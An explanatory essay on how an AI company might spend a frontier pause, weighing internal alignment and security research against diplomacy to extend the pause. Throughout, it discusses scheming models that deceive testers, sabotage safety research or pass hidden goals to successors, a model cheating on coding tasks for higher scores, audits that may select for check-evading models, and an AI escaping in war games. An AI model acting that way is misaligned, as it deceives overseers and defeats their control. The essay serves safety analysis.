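# Alignment research or outside agreement: how best to use a pause by a leading AI company

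## What a frontier pause is and what its months can be spent on

A frontier pause is a decision by a leading AI company to temporarily stop making its most capable models more capable. The company may go on selling the models it already has, and its staff and computers keep working on other things. The motive is usually safety, because developers train these systems rather than programming them line by line, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check that a very capable one will keep doing what its developers and users intend.

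A pause by one company cannot last long, because its rivals keep working. People who favour such pauses disagree about how to use the few months they provide. Some would spend them on research and protective work inside the company. Others would spend them on getting governments and competitors to slow down too, so that the pause can last longer. A third group thinks the best projects do both. The dispute was largely theoretical until 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, twice stopped some of its frontier work.

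### Why a company would stop

One reason to pause is that people could misuse a model, for example to break into computer networks. A larger reason is what the model could do inside the company. Once AI systems can do AI research, a developer can make a handoff, letting them do nearly all the work of building and checking their successors. If these systems have a hidden flaw in their goals, they may pass it on, and the humans who might have caught it will no longer be doing the checking. The natural time to pause is therefore just before the handoff, when a system could take over the work but it is still unclear whether it should be allowed to.

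Senior people at the AI companies say openly that the companies are not ready. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios reported his post in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), along with one by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

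A developer can also set the stopping point in advance through an if-then commitment. It works out which safeguards it will need by the time each dangerous capability arrives, and halts further capability work if they are not ready, according to *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

### How long one company can wait

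If the company pauses and its nearest rival does not, the pause can usefully last only as long as the company's lead, which is the time the rival would need to match its strongest model. If the company is still paused when the lead runs out, it has changed only who reaches the dangerous level first, and that developer will be one that chose not to pause. The company could stay paused anyway, publish its safety methods and hope the rival uses them. But few chief executives would choose to let a rival overtake them, and a rival in a hurry has little reason to adopt methods that slow it down.

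The size of the lead depends on who counts as the nearest rival. Among the top American companies, it is short. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder, in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, reported that the top model had changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. These figures may understate a company's real lead, because the count treats each model separately and a company's unreleased models can be further ahead than its public ones.

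The gap with China is wider. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that they may fall behind by up to nine months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and build on, have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. So if a pausing company persuaded only its American competitors to stop with it, it would have until somebody outside that group caught up, which on these figures means perhaps four to nine months instead of perhaps two.

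Companies are therefore reluctant to pause first. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", citing intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), wrote that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. Experts told Fortune (2026) much the same, adding that the companies want a verifiable slowdown that holds everyone to the same rules at the same time. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has rejected a pause outright, arguing that China would not join it.

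The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's obvious retort to the petitioners: "They could just stop." He is right that a leading company could stop for as long as its lead lasts.

### The surgical pause

*Pause For Thought* (Scott Alexander, 2023) summarises a debate among forecasters, campaigners and researchers who all thought AI was dangerous but mostly disagreed about pausing it. The simplest proposal was the six-month pause that thousands of people had called for in an open letter that year, but the debate's organiser could not find anyone to defend it. Chips would keep improving during the six months, so companies would make one large jump at the end instead of several small ones. Careful companies were also the most likely to honour the pause, and they would fall behind the rest.

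The surgical pause, as Alexander calls it, aims to keep the benefit of a pause without the waste. It would start right before dangerous AI is developed, because alignment research goes better with advanced systems to experiment on, and last almost as long as the lead over rivals. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the right length is 1.9999 years.

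No company could time a pause that precisely. Restarting takes time, and after a handoff the AI systems in charge would need some slack to work carefully instead of racing. A company with a six-month lead might sensibly plan to use four or five months of it. Alexander also concedes that the leader may not know when it is on the verge of dangerous AI, or how far ahead it is. Proponents reply that it should be very conservative about both. That is reasonable advice, but stopping early and restarting early both leave fewer months of pause for when they are most useful.

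The surgical pause is attractive because a single leading company can carry it out without asking anyone. Alexander adds that the company could gain more time with the consent of governments and other companies. An extension is the additional time gained when a government, a rival or several states agree to slow down too.

Extensions could be far longer than the lead. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) assumes that a leading company acting alone has two to nine months for safety work and will aim for a rapid, possibly "janky" handoff. It assumes one to three years if the US government supports the effort, and about ten with strong international cooperation, as long as the delay in *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends. These figures are one researcher's planning assumptions, and each increase requires more political will. Still, ten years is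 so much longer than a few months that even a modest chance of gaining part of the difference deserves attention.

### Two uses for the time

Alignment work is research meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and to check that it does. Suppose researchers at the pausing company suspect that its newest model behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested. They spend the pause building tests that the model cannot tell from ordinary work, look for cases where it misbehaves, change its training and test again. In a statement included in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July petition says that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

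The months can also be spent on security work, which protects models, code and computers against theft, sabotage and unauthorised use by people or AI systems. Security also protects the pause itself, because a rival that steals the model catches up immediately.

Buying time is any effort to secure an extension. It includes persuasion, negotiation and building verification, which lets each party to an agreement check that the others keep it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI development as models grow more powerful, Axios reported. Another example is the petition, whose signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI. Mowshowitz stresses that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

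### What the two uses compete for

A company can do alignment research and seek outside agreement at the same time during a pause. A lawyer drafting an agreement doesn't slow down an engineer running an experiment. The company has to divide the few resources that both kinds of work need, rather than the months themselves.

Senior researchers are the clearest case. The people who can find out why a model misbehaves are often the same people who can explain it credibly to a minister or design a check that a foreign government would trust, and there are few of them. The guest in an interview that Tom Reed wrote up argued that safety talent should shift to government.

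The chief executive's attention is even scarcer. The chief executive has to defend the pause to customers, investors and staff who want it to end, while heads of government and rival chief executives want to hear a commitment from the person who can make it. Reed's guest estimated that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially. If that is right, a few weeks of one such person's time matter a great deal.

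Alignment research and work on outside agreement compete less for computing power. Alignment experiments can use enormous amounts of it, but persuasion uses hardly any, and a pause frees the machines that would have trained the next model. The two would compete mainly if the company set large numbers of AI agents to work on verification technology while other agents needed the same chips for alignment research.

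Alignment researchers do not need political credibility to run an experiment, but a company asking for a slowdown relies heavily on it and may not have much. The Next Web reported that critics of the July petition suspected the large companies of lobbying to protect their own position. Alex Bores, a New York Assemblymember, complained of tech companies that say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Pausing at real commercial cost is one of the few ways a company can answer such criticism. But if it raises an alarm that later looks false, the next one would be harder to raise.

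Alignment research and the search for outside agreement don't directly compete for evidence about the model, because both can use the same findings. If researchers catch the model deceiving its overseers, they learn what to fix, and a government gains a reason to act. But the evidence comes from alignment work, so a company that moved all its researchers into persuasion would soon have nothing new to show. Disclosing a full account of a weakness may also help an attacker.

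### Why late months are worth more

Most people in this dispute think a month just before the danger point is worth more than a month a year earlier. Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Slowing AI*, gives the main reasons. By then the models are powerful enough to help with safety research. Researchers can see what the dangerous systems will look like, so they waste less effort on the wrong problems. And a developer can spend the extra time and resources needed to make a particular system safe (the "alignment tax"), because the system exists. Even some opponents of pausing share the premise. Nora Belrose, who argued in the 2023 debate that a pause would backfire, thought alignment research done before there were interesting AI systems to study had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan, another participant, thought that was too harsh on the early work.

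AI agents have since strengthened the argument. One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, since a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, a weak early model, would have changed nothing. After seeing how much agents speed up the best alignment researchers, the commenter now thinks an extra six months might decide the outcome. This is one person's impression, but if AI help triples a researcher's output, two months of pause yield as much research as six months used to.

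A company can also use its lead only once. Stein-Perlman points out that most ways of slowing AI do not make it harder to slow it again later, because a policy that slows dangerous AI today makes similar policies more likely. A lead is an exception, because a company that uses it up now will not have it later, when the months would be worth more.

The argument has limits. A company that waits for the last safe moment may miss it, and a stronger model is more dangerous to experiment on. The argument also applies better to research than to diplomacy. Governments will probably be more alert near the end, and Stein-Perlman grants that new opportunities may appear, but he also expects a more crowded field. Negotiations take time, and faster research does little to shorten them. Much of Mowshowitz's case for the July petition is that if nobody lays the groundwork in advance, coordination will come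 too late or rely on much worse mechanisms. A company that only starts seeking an extension when its pause begins has probably started late.

### The question

Suppose the lead is fixed at *L* months. Let *s* be the share of the contested resources, mostly the working time of senior researchers and the chief executive, that the company puts into buying time. The rest, 1 − *s*, goes into alignment and security work. Raising *s* means less of that work gets done within the *L* months, but it may raise the probability of an extension, during which the work could continue. Which value of *s* gives the lowest probability of catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI systems or die because of them?

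If the company spends none of its effort on seeking outside agreement (*s* = 0), it does all the safety work it can, then has to resume development whether or not that work is finished. If it spends all of its effort on agreement (*s* = 1), it reaches the end of its lead with either an agreement or almost nothing to show for the pause. The trade-off is less severe for projects that advance both goals. For everything else, the best division depends on how much risk a month of research removes, how much the company's effort can change the odds of extending the pause, and how many months of real safety work an extension would provide.

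## The case for spending the pause on alignment and security work inside the company

Some researchers would spend nearly all of the contested time on the company's own models. They doubt that anyone will extend the pause. They expect the company to hand its research over to AI systems when its lead runs out, whatever condition those systems are in, so they think it should spend the months improving that condition.

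Detailed plans for using a pause this way used to be scarce. A member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, complained about this in *What's the short timeline plan?*, a post about what to do if AI could replace a top company researcher by 2027. In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote a much fuller plan, an alignment roadmap that supplements the AI 2040 scenario, though they call it a very rough draft. They don't belong wholly to this camp, because they also want the company to put some effort into buying time, but most of the roadmap is about what technical staff should do with a short lead.

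### The roadmap's four phases

Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. They also assume that its leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as delaying for several months, but will still lean towards going ahead. The plan would also suit a US government willing to restrain its own companies but not to fall behind China.

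The preparation phase has already begun and lasts until AI systems make the company's AI researchers about three times as productive. Until then, the systems are too weak to be a major threat by themselves or to transform safety research.

During mitigation, the systems may be capable of scheming, which means pretending to share their developers' aims while secretly working against them. They are also now very useful to safety researchers. The company keeps making its models more capable, restricts and monitors what they do, and tries to get as much trustworthy safety research out of them as it can. Greenblatt and Larsen most fear an AI that secretly gives its successors its own aims, because AI systems will by then be doing much of the work of designing and training the next model. Their next worry is an AI that sabotages the safety research, since the whole plan depends on that research.

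The pause starts when a model is capable enough to take over the company's research but the company cannot yet trust it. The company then stops raising the model's general abilities and uses most of its remaining lead to find out whether the model can be trusted and, if not, to fix it.

At the handoff, AI systems take charge of research, strategy and the response to outside threats. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. A company could require a human to approve every decision and still have handed over trust, if nobody there could tell good AI advice from bad.

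Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to follow this plan. They think a typical company will push capabilities too far too fast, insist that humans are still in the loop, and hand off to AIs by default because the humans can no longer keep up.

### Why stop at the weakest system that could take over

Under the roadmap, the company would pause at the least capable system that could automate both AI research and the safety research that has to accompany it. Pausing earlier would use up part of the company's lead when each month of the pause was worth less. The argument also assumes the risk of reaching that point is fairly low, provided the company's monitoring and restrictions work.

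*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), a Redwood Research paper that Greenblatt co-wrote and the roadmap draws on, gives the reasons for not going further. More capable systems are more likely to scheme and are harder to oversee. If the company hands off to a system that turns out to be hostile, its chance of recovering is slightly better when the system is weaker.

A smarter system would finish the remaining safety work sooner, but not by enough to matter. Suppose one system works 20 times as fast as a human and a smarter one works 500 times as fast. A year of human work would take the slower system about 18 days and the faster one less than a day. People need at least a few months to make it safe to hand the work to either system, so using the smarter one saves only about two and a half weeks and adds risk. Once the slower system is trusted, it can also study whether building the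 faster one is a good idea.

Recognising the stopping point will be difficult. Larsen roughly guesses, with 80% confidence, that a system at this level would speed up AI research by between five and 100 times. A company working with a range that wide could easily stop too early or too late.

Greenblatt and Larsen would stop sooner in some cases, such as when a company can't keep its models under control all the way up to the stopping point or has poor security. If American companies are coordinating with each other and China advances mainly by stealing their models, slowing down slows China too, so the American companies lose almost nothing. Greenblatt and Larsen would go further only in unusual cases, for instance if the company had strong evidence that a more capable model would not scheme.

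The company must also leave the AI systems some of its lead for after the handoff. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* raises the possibility that development would slow down after a handoff, contrary to what most people expect, but AI systems with no lead left would find it hard to slow down. Redwood Research guesses that well-prepared AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they had about a month of lead time.

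That guess rests on the hope that trusted systems can bootstrap, so that the first ones need only be good enough for each generation to make the next more trustworthy and more competent. Greenblatt and his co-author think something like this is real, but they admit that they don't know how good the first generation has to be. The month would also take up much of a short lead. If a company led by seven weeks, the median time that recent models have spent at the top of Epoch AI's index, it would have less than three weeks left for the pause itself.

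### What the pause has to deliver

The company most needs evidence that the model isn't deceiving its testers, because without it every other test result is suspect. This evidence is hard to get, since a scheming model will try to avoid being caught and studied. The roadmap therefore relies heavily on stand-ins. Researchers can set up training so that a model actually schemes, or train one to act as a schemer might. They can also study a milder behavior with the same structure, such as a model voicing conservative opinions only when it is confident that the user is conservative. They then test ways to detect or remove the behavior, and hope that what works on the stand-in will work on a real schemer.

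The roadmap tentatively estimates that half the value of this research will come from models that came to scheme fairly naturally, a third from the milder analogies, and a sixth from models trained to imitate schemers, which are the easiest to make but the most likely to mislead. If none of this works, researchers can fall back on methods they have good reason to trust in advance, such as keeping the model's reasoning readable so that it can't plan a deception unobserved.

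Once researchers have ruled out deception, they need tests that predict how the model will behave after the handoff. Some of its later tasks, such as building a smarter AI, are too dangerous to rehearse, so the roadmap suggests testing related skills where people can check the answers. Researchers might ask a model to rediscover findings from unpublished safety research, or train it on a restricted set of texts and see whether it arrives at later discoveries. They might have it design a rocket without test flights and then see whether the rocket flies. They would keep some kinds of test out of training, because a model that has practised on a test may have learned only how to pass it.

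The model must also do good work on problems where nobody can easily check the answer, such as whether an argument for a successor's safety is sound. AI training works best where a computer or a person can score the result, so models tend to be weakest on such problems, and they can produce bad philosophy that reads like good philosophy. Commercial pressure will solve part of the problem, since customers want systems that do what they are asked. But it won't solve scheming because, as Redwood Research points out, a scheming model looks at least as good to customers as an honest one.

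Security work protects the company's lead, but it also matters because an outsider who tampered with the training could give the model a hidden loyalty. The company would then hand its future over to that outsider's agent. Greenblatt and Larsen list several possible defences, including stronger protection against sabotage and methods for catching scheming models, which might also detect planted loyalties. For security in general, they prioritise preventing theft of the model.

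### How much faster the research would go

The roadmap estimates that AI help will make safety research about three times as fast, on average, during the period when it makes the company's AI research staff between three and 15 times as productive. One version of the estimate uses a simple rule:

safety speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

The rule gives a safety speed-up of 1.9 when AI research labour is three times as productive, and 5.1 when it is 15 times as productive. At 6.7 times, the geometric mean of 3 and 15, it gives 3.1, close to the roadmap's average of three.

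The exponent, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, is below one because safety research is more confused than ordinary AI research and its results are harder to verify, so AI systems have less clear goals to work towards. However, safety research depends more on thinking and less on computing power, so abundant AI labour should help it more. Greenblatt and Larsen judge that the confusion and the difficulty of verification outweigh this advantage. They expect safety research to fall further behind beyond the 15-fold point, where people would struggle to check the results and to get the models to do their best work.

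The same rule has a discouraging implication, because rivals will have AI help too. If a rival is six months behind at today's pace and its own AI systems make its progress 15 times faster, it catches up in 12 days. In that time, the pausing company's safety researchers, working five times as fast with AI help, do about two months' worth of work. If neither side had AI help, they would have had six months. The real loss should be smaller, since the rival's models are assumed to be weaker and its experiments still need chips. But a company can't count on AI help to make up for a short lead if that help also lets rivals catch up sooner.

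### Catching misalignment and trying again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a plan that requires less understanding of why alignment succeeds or fails. The company trains a model by ordinary methods and audits it several times during training, for example by examining its internal workings or trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, researchers look for the likely cause, go back to a point before the problem arose, change the training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release and repeat this process if something goes wrong. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as best they can why alignment looks so difficult.

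Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. When it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found that they were cheating on coding tasks to earn higher scores, and it partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

The plan works only if the cycle ends after a reasonably small number of rounds and a model that no longer sets off any alarms is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic thinks half a dozen different detection methods, all done well, would be enough for systems at about the level of human experts.

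A made-up example shows what that confidence requires. Suppose the company has six checks, each of which independently catches half of all dangerously misaligned models. Then one misaligned model in 64 gets past all six. If half of the company's training attempts produce a misaligned model, and well-aligned models always pass, the first model to pass has a 1.5% chance of being misaligned. If nine attempts in ten go wrong, the chance is 12%. If the checks also share blind spots, so that together they miss one misaligned model in eight, those chances rise to 11% and 53%. So the same clean results could mean that the model is probably safe or probably dangerous, depending on how hard alignment is and how much the checks' blind spots overlap.

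Repetition makes this worse, because each time researchers change the training in response to an alarm, they slightly favour models that don't set off alarms, whether or not those models are safe. Anthropic thinks a company with excellent and varied checks might go through thousands of rounds without much harm, while one with only two or three checks might be in trouble after a handful. It proposes that researchers who know all the checks try to build a misaligned model that can pass them. If they succeed, the checks aren't good enough. The company learns less if they fail, because there are many kinds of misaligned model they didn't think to build.

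Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that thorough testing might have caught essentially all the naturally occurring misalignment it had seen. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic would have no record of a case that escaped every test.

The two plans fit together well. Anthropic expects its method to fail for systems that reason much better than people do, and the roadmap places the pause before that point. A company could therefore spend much of its pause going through Anthropic's cycle. The number of rounds it could complete is uncertain, since each one may require discarding a large part of an expensive training run. Anthropic concedes that if alignment turns out to be slow and costly, the plan works only if competitors and regulators leave developers enough time.

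### Why put this work ahead of diplomacy

The simplest argument for alignment and security work is that the company controls it. The company can reassign researchers and computers without anyone's consent, whereas extending the pause requires the agreement of others, who may never give it. In planning figures published in 2025, Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7% with the strongest cooperation and 75% with almost no dedicated effort, which leaves a lot of room to reduce the risk without a treaty. After weighing the risk in each situation against its likelihood, Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into cases where a company acts alone or where only a small team inside it is trying to reduce the risk, and stressed the role of company staff and leaders.

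Alignment and security work also keeps its value if diplomacy fails, which its supporters think is likely. AI 2040 recommends an international slowdown, but its authors give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, according to a column by the company Timewell (2026). Without a signed agreement, a system for verifying compliance would be worth little, but a better test for deception would still be useful.

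Those odds also cast doubt on the argument from control. In the path that the AI 2040 group considers most likely, at 25% to 50%, a company's leaders do little about the risk and a small team does what it can with limited computing power. The safety researchers then control their own work but not whether the company pauses. Redwood Research gives the example of leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of takeover, than a 20% chance with no risk. Such leaders might ignore a trustworthy AI that advised them to slow down. They might also deny that they were making a handoff, because the idea sounds frightening, and so never do the work that would make it safer.

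Probably the strongest argument on this side is that nobody else can do this work, because only the company has the model. Outside researchers can't examine its internal workings, retrain it or test it at full strength unless the company lets them. Outsiders can do at least some of the persuading and negotiating, even if they can't replace the chief executive in a meeting with a head of government. So when a company sends its best alignment researcher to brief ministers, the research may go undone.

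Successful research can also protect people from other companies' models. If the pausing company finds a reliable way to align AI systems, it can publish the method, and rivals who adopt it become less dangerous even if they never agreed to slow down. Anthropic's plan includes sharing the lessons of each failure with other developers and governments. Greenblatt and Larsen list this as one of the ways their plan could end well, with many companies running aligned systems.

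Developing a safe training method for rivals to adopt works only if the method adds little time or expense. A rival in a race might accept a technique that adds a day to training, but it would probably refuse one that adds three months. The leader, or the AI systems it has trusted, would then have to stay ahead of everyone else while slowed by its own precautions, or else get governments to require the method. Seeking that requirement would mean returning to diplomacy later, with less time. During a pause, work on making a safe method faster and less expensive may therefore be worth as much as work on making it safer.

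### How much a few months can achieve

Greenblatt and Larsen say that a misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their own plan, which describes what to do with too few resources. They would still go ahead in some situations where the risk is substantial, because they expect the next company to be worse.

This weakens any claim that the company should ignore diplomacy because it has a reliable technical alternative, but it doesn't refute the plan. If months of good work cut the risk of takeover from, say, 75% to 55%, the work would be extremely valuable even though takeover would still be the most likely outcome. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, one author wants critics to be able to say plainly that handing off as soon as possible is incredibly dangerous, given the state of alignment. Defenders of the roadmap could agree, but reply that refusing to hand off doesn't stop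 a rival from doing so.

A more specific objection is that some of the work can't be hurried. Suppose the AI systems think 50 times as fast as people. In about ten weeks they could produce ten years' worth of work on whether their successors will be safe. If much of it is conceptual argument, people may need years to check it. Adding more AI systems doesn't help, because people don't yet know whether to trust their judgement. Redwood Research accepts much of this. It expects testing to be "a huge mess" if a company has to do it all in a few months, and much easier with a few years.

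Its main reply is that people may not have to check everything. Researchers can train several versions of a model under weaker or stronger supervision, on shorter or longer tasks, and measure how well good behaviour carries over to harder tasks they can still check. If it carries over well even from weak supervision, they have some reason to expect it to carry over to tasks they can't check. They can also run long trials. If the systems will work for five months after the handoff, researchers who run a one-month trial have to extrapolate only fivefold in duration, and systems running at 50 times human speed would do about four years of human work in that month.

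Redwood Research also argues for a modest standard, that AI systems need only match the good judgement and honest intentions of thoughtful human safety researchers. Those researchers disagree deeply with each other, yet most people would accept a group of them doing this work if they had enough time. AI systems that met the standard might do as well, and could then improve on it.

The standard seems reasonable, but the extrapolation is harder to accept. Researchers would be measuring a trend on problems they can check and applying it to problems they can't, and nothing guarantees that the trend will continue. Redwood Research itself doesn't expect these tests to provide high assurance. A short pause is therefore better suited to building stand-ins for schemers, repairing faulty training and protecting the model from theft, which researchers can do within a few months, especially with AI help.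 An extension would help most with learning whether to trust a system's judgement on questions that people take years to answer.

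## The case for spending the pause on making it longer

Some people doubt that a company can make a handoff safe in a few months, however well it uses them. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote AI 2040, argued in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that building a mind that is smarter than people and shares their values will probably take more than a year. Developers can't just find and fix each fault, because a clever misaligned system may hide its faults until it is too late to correct them. Developers will also change their methods several times on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, and some of those changes may force them to stop or start again. Safe methods may also take longer.

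If this is right, the most useful thing a company can get out of its pause is a longer pause.

### One month for everyone

In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published a forum post urging many alignment researchers to switch to buying time, meaning work that delays dangerous AI. (Thomas Larsen later worked on both AI 2040 and the alignment roadmap.) Their main argument was that one more alignment researcher adds one person's work to the field, while someone who delays dangerous AI by a month gives every alignment researcher in the world an extra month. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were working on buying time and recommended raising that share to between 40% and 60%.

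A commenter called Emrik worked out the arithmetic. Suppose *n* researchers do equally good work and *T* years remain. Someone who spends all *T* years on alignment adds *T* researcher-years. Someone who uses the same years to delay AI by *d* years adds *n* × *d*. Buying time is then the better choice if

*n* × *d* > *T*

With, say, 500 researchers and five years left, a delay of just under four days is enough to break even.

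Most people don't know how to delay a whole industry by four days. Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that an hour spent on buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. In a field of 500 equally good researchers, each hour of effort would then delay AI by 11 to 36 seconds. That is still a net gain, but a modest error in the estimate could eliminate it.

The post also includes an example close to the position of a pausing company, in which a developer about to release a powerful model finds misaligned behaviour in a test, slows down and warns the others. Larsen and colleagues thought time gained at that point was especially valuable, because a year of alignment research with AI assistants might be worth five to ten times as much as a year of research in 2022. They added that some research has to be done in sequence, so hiring more people can't replace time.

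The multiplier is smaller when one company pauses than when the whole field does, because outside researchers can't do much with a model they can't access. It grows if an agreement makes the company's rivals pause too, since their safety teams then have more time to study their own models.

### Who should do the asking

Many replies to the 2022 post were about who is suited to this work. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought buying time was among the best things he could do, but that the world would be a lot worse if more people followed the post's advice. Campaigners are tempted to exaggerate, and telling people how powerful AI will become may make them want to help build it. Another commenter thought that anyone the post persuaded to switch was probably a poor fit for such ambitious work, because a promising strategist would have noticed before late 2022 that strategy mattered.

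Larsen and colleagues had proposed that people with a chance of being among the best alignment researchers should stay in research, and the rest should buy time for them. They thought the best researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, while skill at buying time varied less. Emrik doubted that it varied less, because a few people have most of the social influence.

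The rule is awkward for a pausing company because its best researchers are often the people ministers most want to hear from. A company that followed the rule would send good communicators with solid technical knowledge to most meetings, and would take its best researchers away from their research only when a government would believe nobody else.

### Plan A: a slowdown with AI doing the research

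People who favour buying time disagree about what to ask for. AI 2040 sets out five options for a future US president. Under Plan D, companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the United States slows down only by the few months its lead over China allows. This is much like a lone company's pause, but on a national scale. Plan B adds efforts to hold China back, possibly including sabotage. Plan S shuts down frontier development.

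Plan A, the recommended option, is a verified deal between the United States and China that other countries later join. In the scenario, it delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under the deal, governments ban companies from letting AI systems drive a runaway acceleration of AI research. Companies publish what they do in their research data centres, but not what customers do with their products. Other companies and countries can then catch up, so no single developer gets far ahead. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began.

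Under Plan A, developers pause briefly, then resume improving their systems until AI outperforms top human experts in the mid-2030s, and stop there. Kokotajlo thinks people can probably control systems at this level, which would also be capable enough to transform the economy and do most of the alignment research.

80,000 Hours describes several stages that this research would go through. Developers first build strong controls, with independently trained AIs watching one another and teams of people trying to defeat the safeguards. Next they produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every situation. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment and try to design successors that people can understand better or even prove safe. If they fail, the pause can continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish this work alone in a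 decade, but a billion trustworthy AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people might do it in a few years.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, slightly above the 3% to 15% in the Timewell column. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. They still recommend it because they think every alternative they know of is worse.

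### MIRI's plan: a halt for as long as it takes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, wants a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and supervise smaller runs above 10²². People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

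The coalition would also restrict some research. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea, but they support it here because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued for ten years, developers could match today's models with about 1/59,000 of the computation, and inspectors would have to look for dangerous training on ordinary computers.

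The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a long record of solving problems and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. But nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders who have prepared for a long halt can shorten it.

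MIRI's leaders explain their pessimism in more detail in "How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?", a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that scientists usually find the right theory after reality has shown them that an earlier one was wrong. Astronomers, for instance, believed for more than a thousand years that the Sun went round the Earth. With superintelligence, the first wrong theory might kill everyone. MIRI's leaders think people could probably solve alignment in a hundred years with unlimited retries, but without retries might well settle on a wrong answer even after three hundred years of theory.

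This argument is also a problem for MIRI's plan. If three centuries of theory might not be enough, a thirty-year halt won't be enough either, unless people find a safer way to test their ideas or become much better at judging them. Some supporters of a long halt hope people could use the time to enhance human intelligence.

### Where the two plans part

The biggest disagreement is over whether stronger AIs can safely do the alignment research, which Plan A depends on. Scher and colleagues reply that the first human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that systems capable enough to solve it are more likely to be dangerous. Developers would also need those systems either to be aligned already or to do useful work under control despite being misaligned. Scher and colleagues think that each is unlikely at first sight and that developers would struggle to justify confidence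 in either.

MIRI therefore rejects waiting until the last safe moment. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once a model exists that can automate AI research, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new models, which requires much more intrusive inspections. A company that pauses just before its handoff has probably already built what MIRI wanted to prevent.

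The plans also depend on how long a deal could last. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the scenario's prediction that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons fell apart after thirty years. A deal with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. With a 2% yearly chance of collapse, those figures rise to 82% and 55%.

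If a halt collapses, the race resumes with much less research done than Plan A's AIs would have finished by then. A secret project might also overtake the public projects during a long halt, whereas under Plan A they could speed up to stay ahead. AI 2040 says a halt would be better if the deal were stable and stronger AIs added little to safety. Its preference for Plan A therefore depends on forecasts about diplomacy and technology, and it acknowledges that it is uncertain.

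There is less evidence about which plan would be easier to get adopted. Kokotajlo guesses that Plan A is more feasible, but would consider switching to a halt if that turned out to be more feasible. Plan A offers governments enormous economic growth, which a halt does not. But voters can easily understand "stop", and Plan A requires regulators to keep making fine judgements about what is safe. One commenter in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a discussion from September 2026, thought that recent political momentum pointed much more towards a halt.

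The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Players representing the United States and China quite often agree to a sudden shutdown, usually after an AI has escaped and it is too late to help. These results reflect only players' guesses about how leaders would act, but they suggest that frightened leaders might choose the simpler plan.

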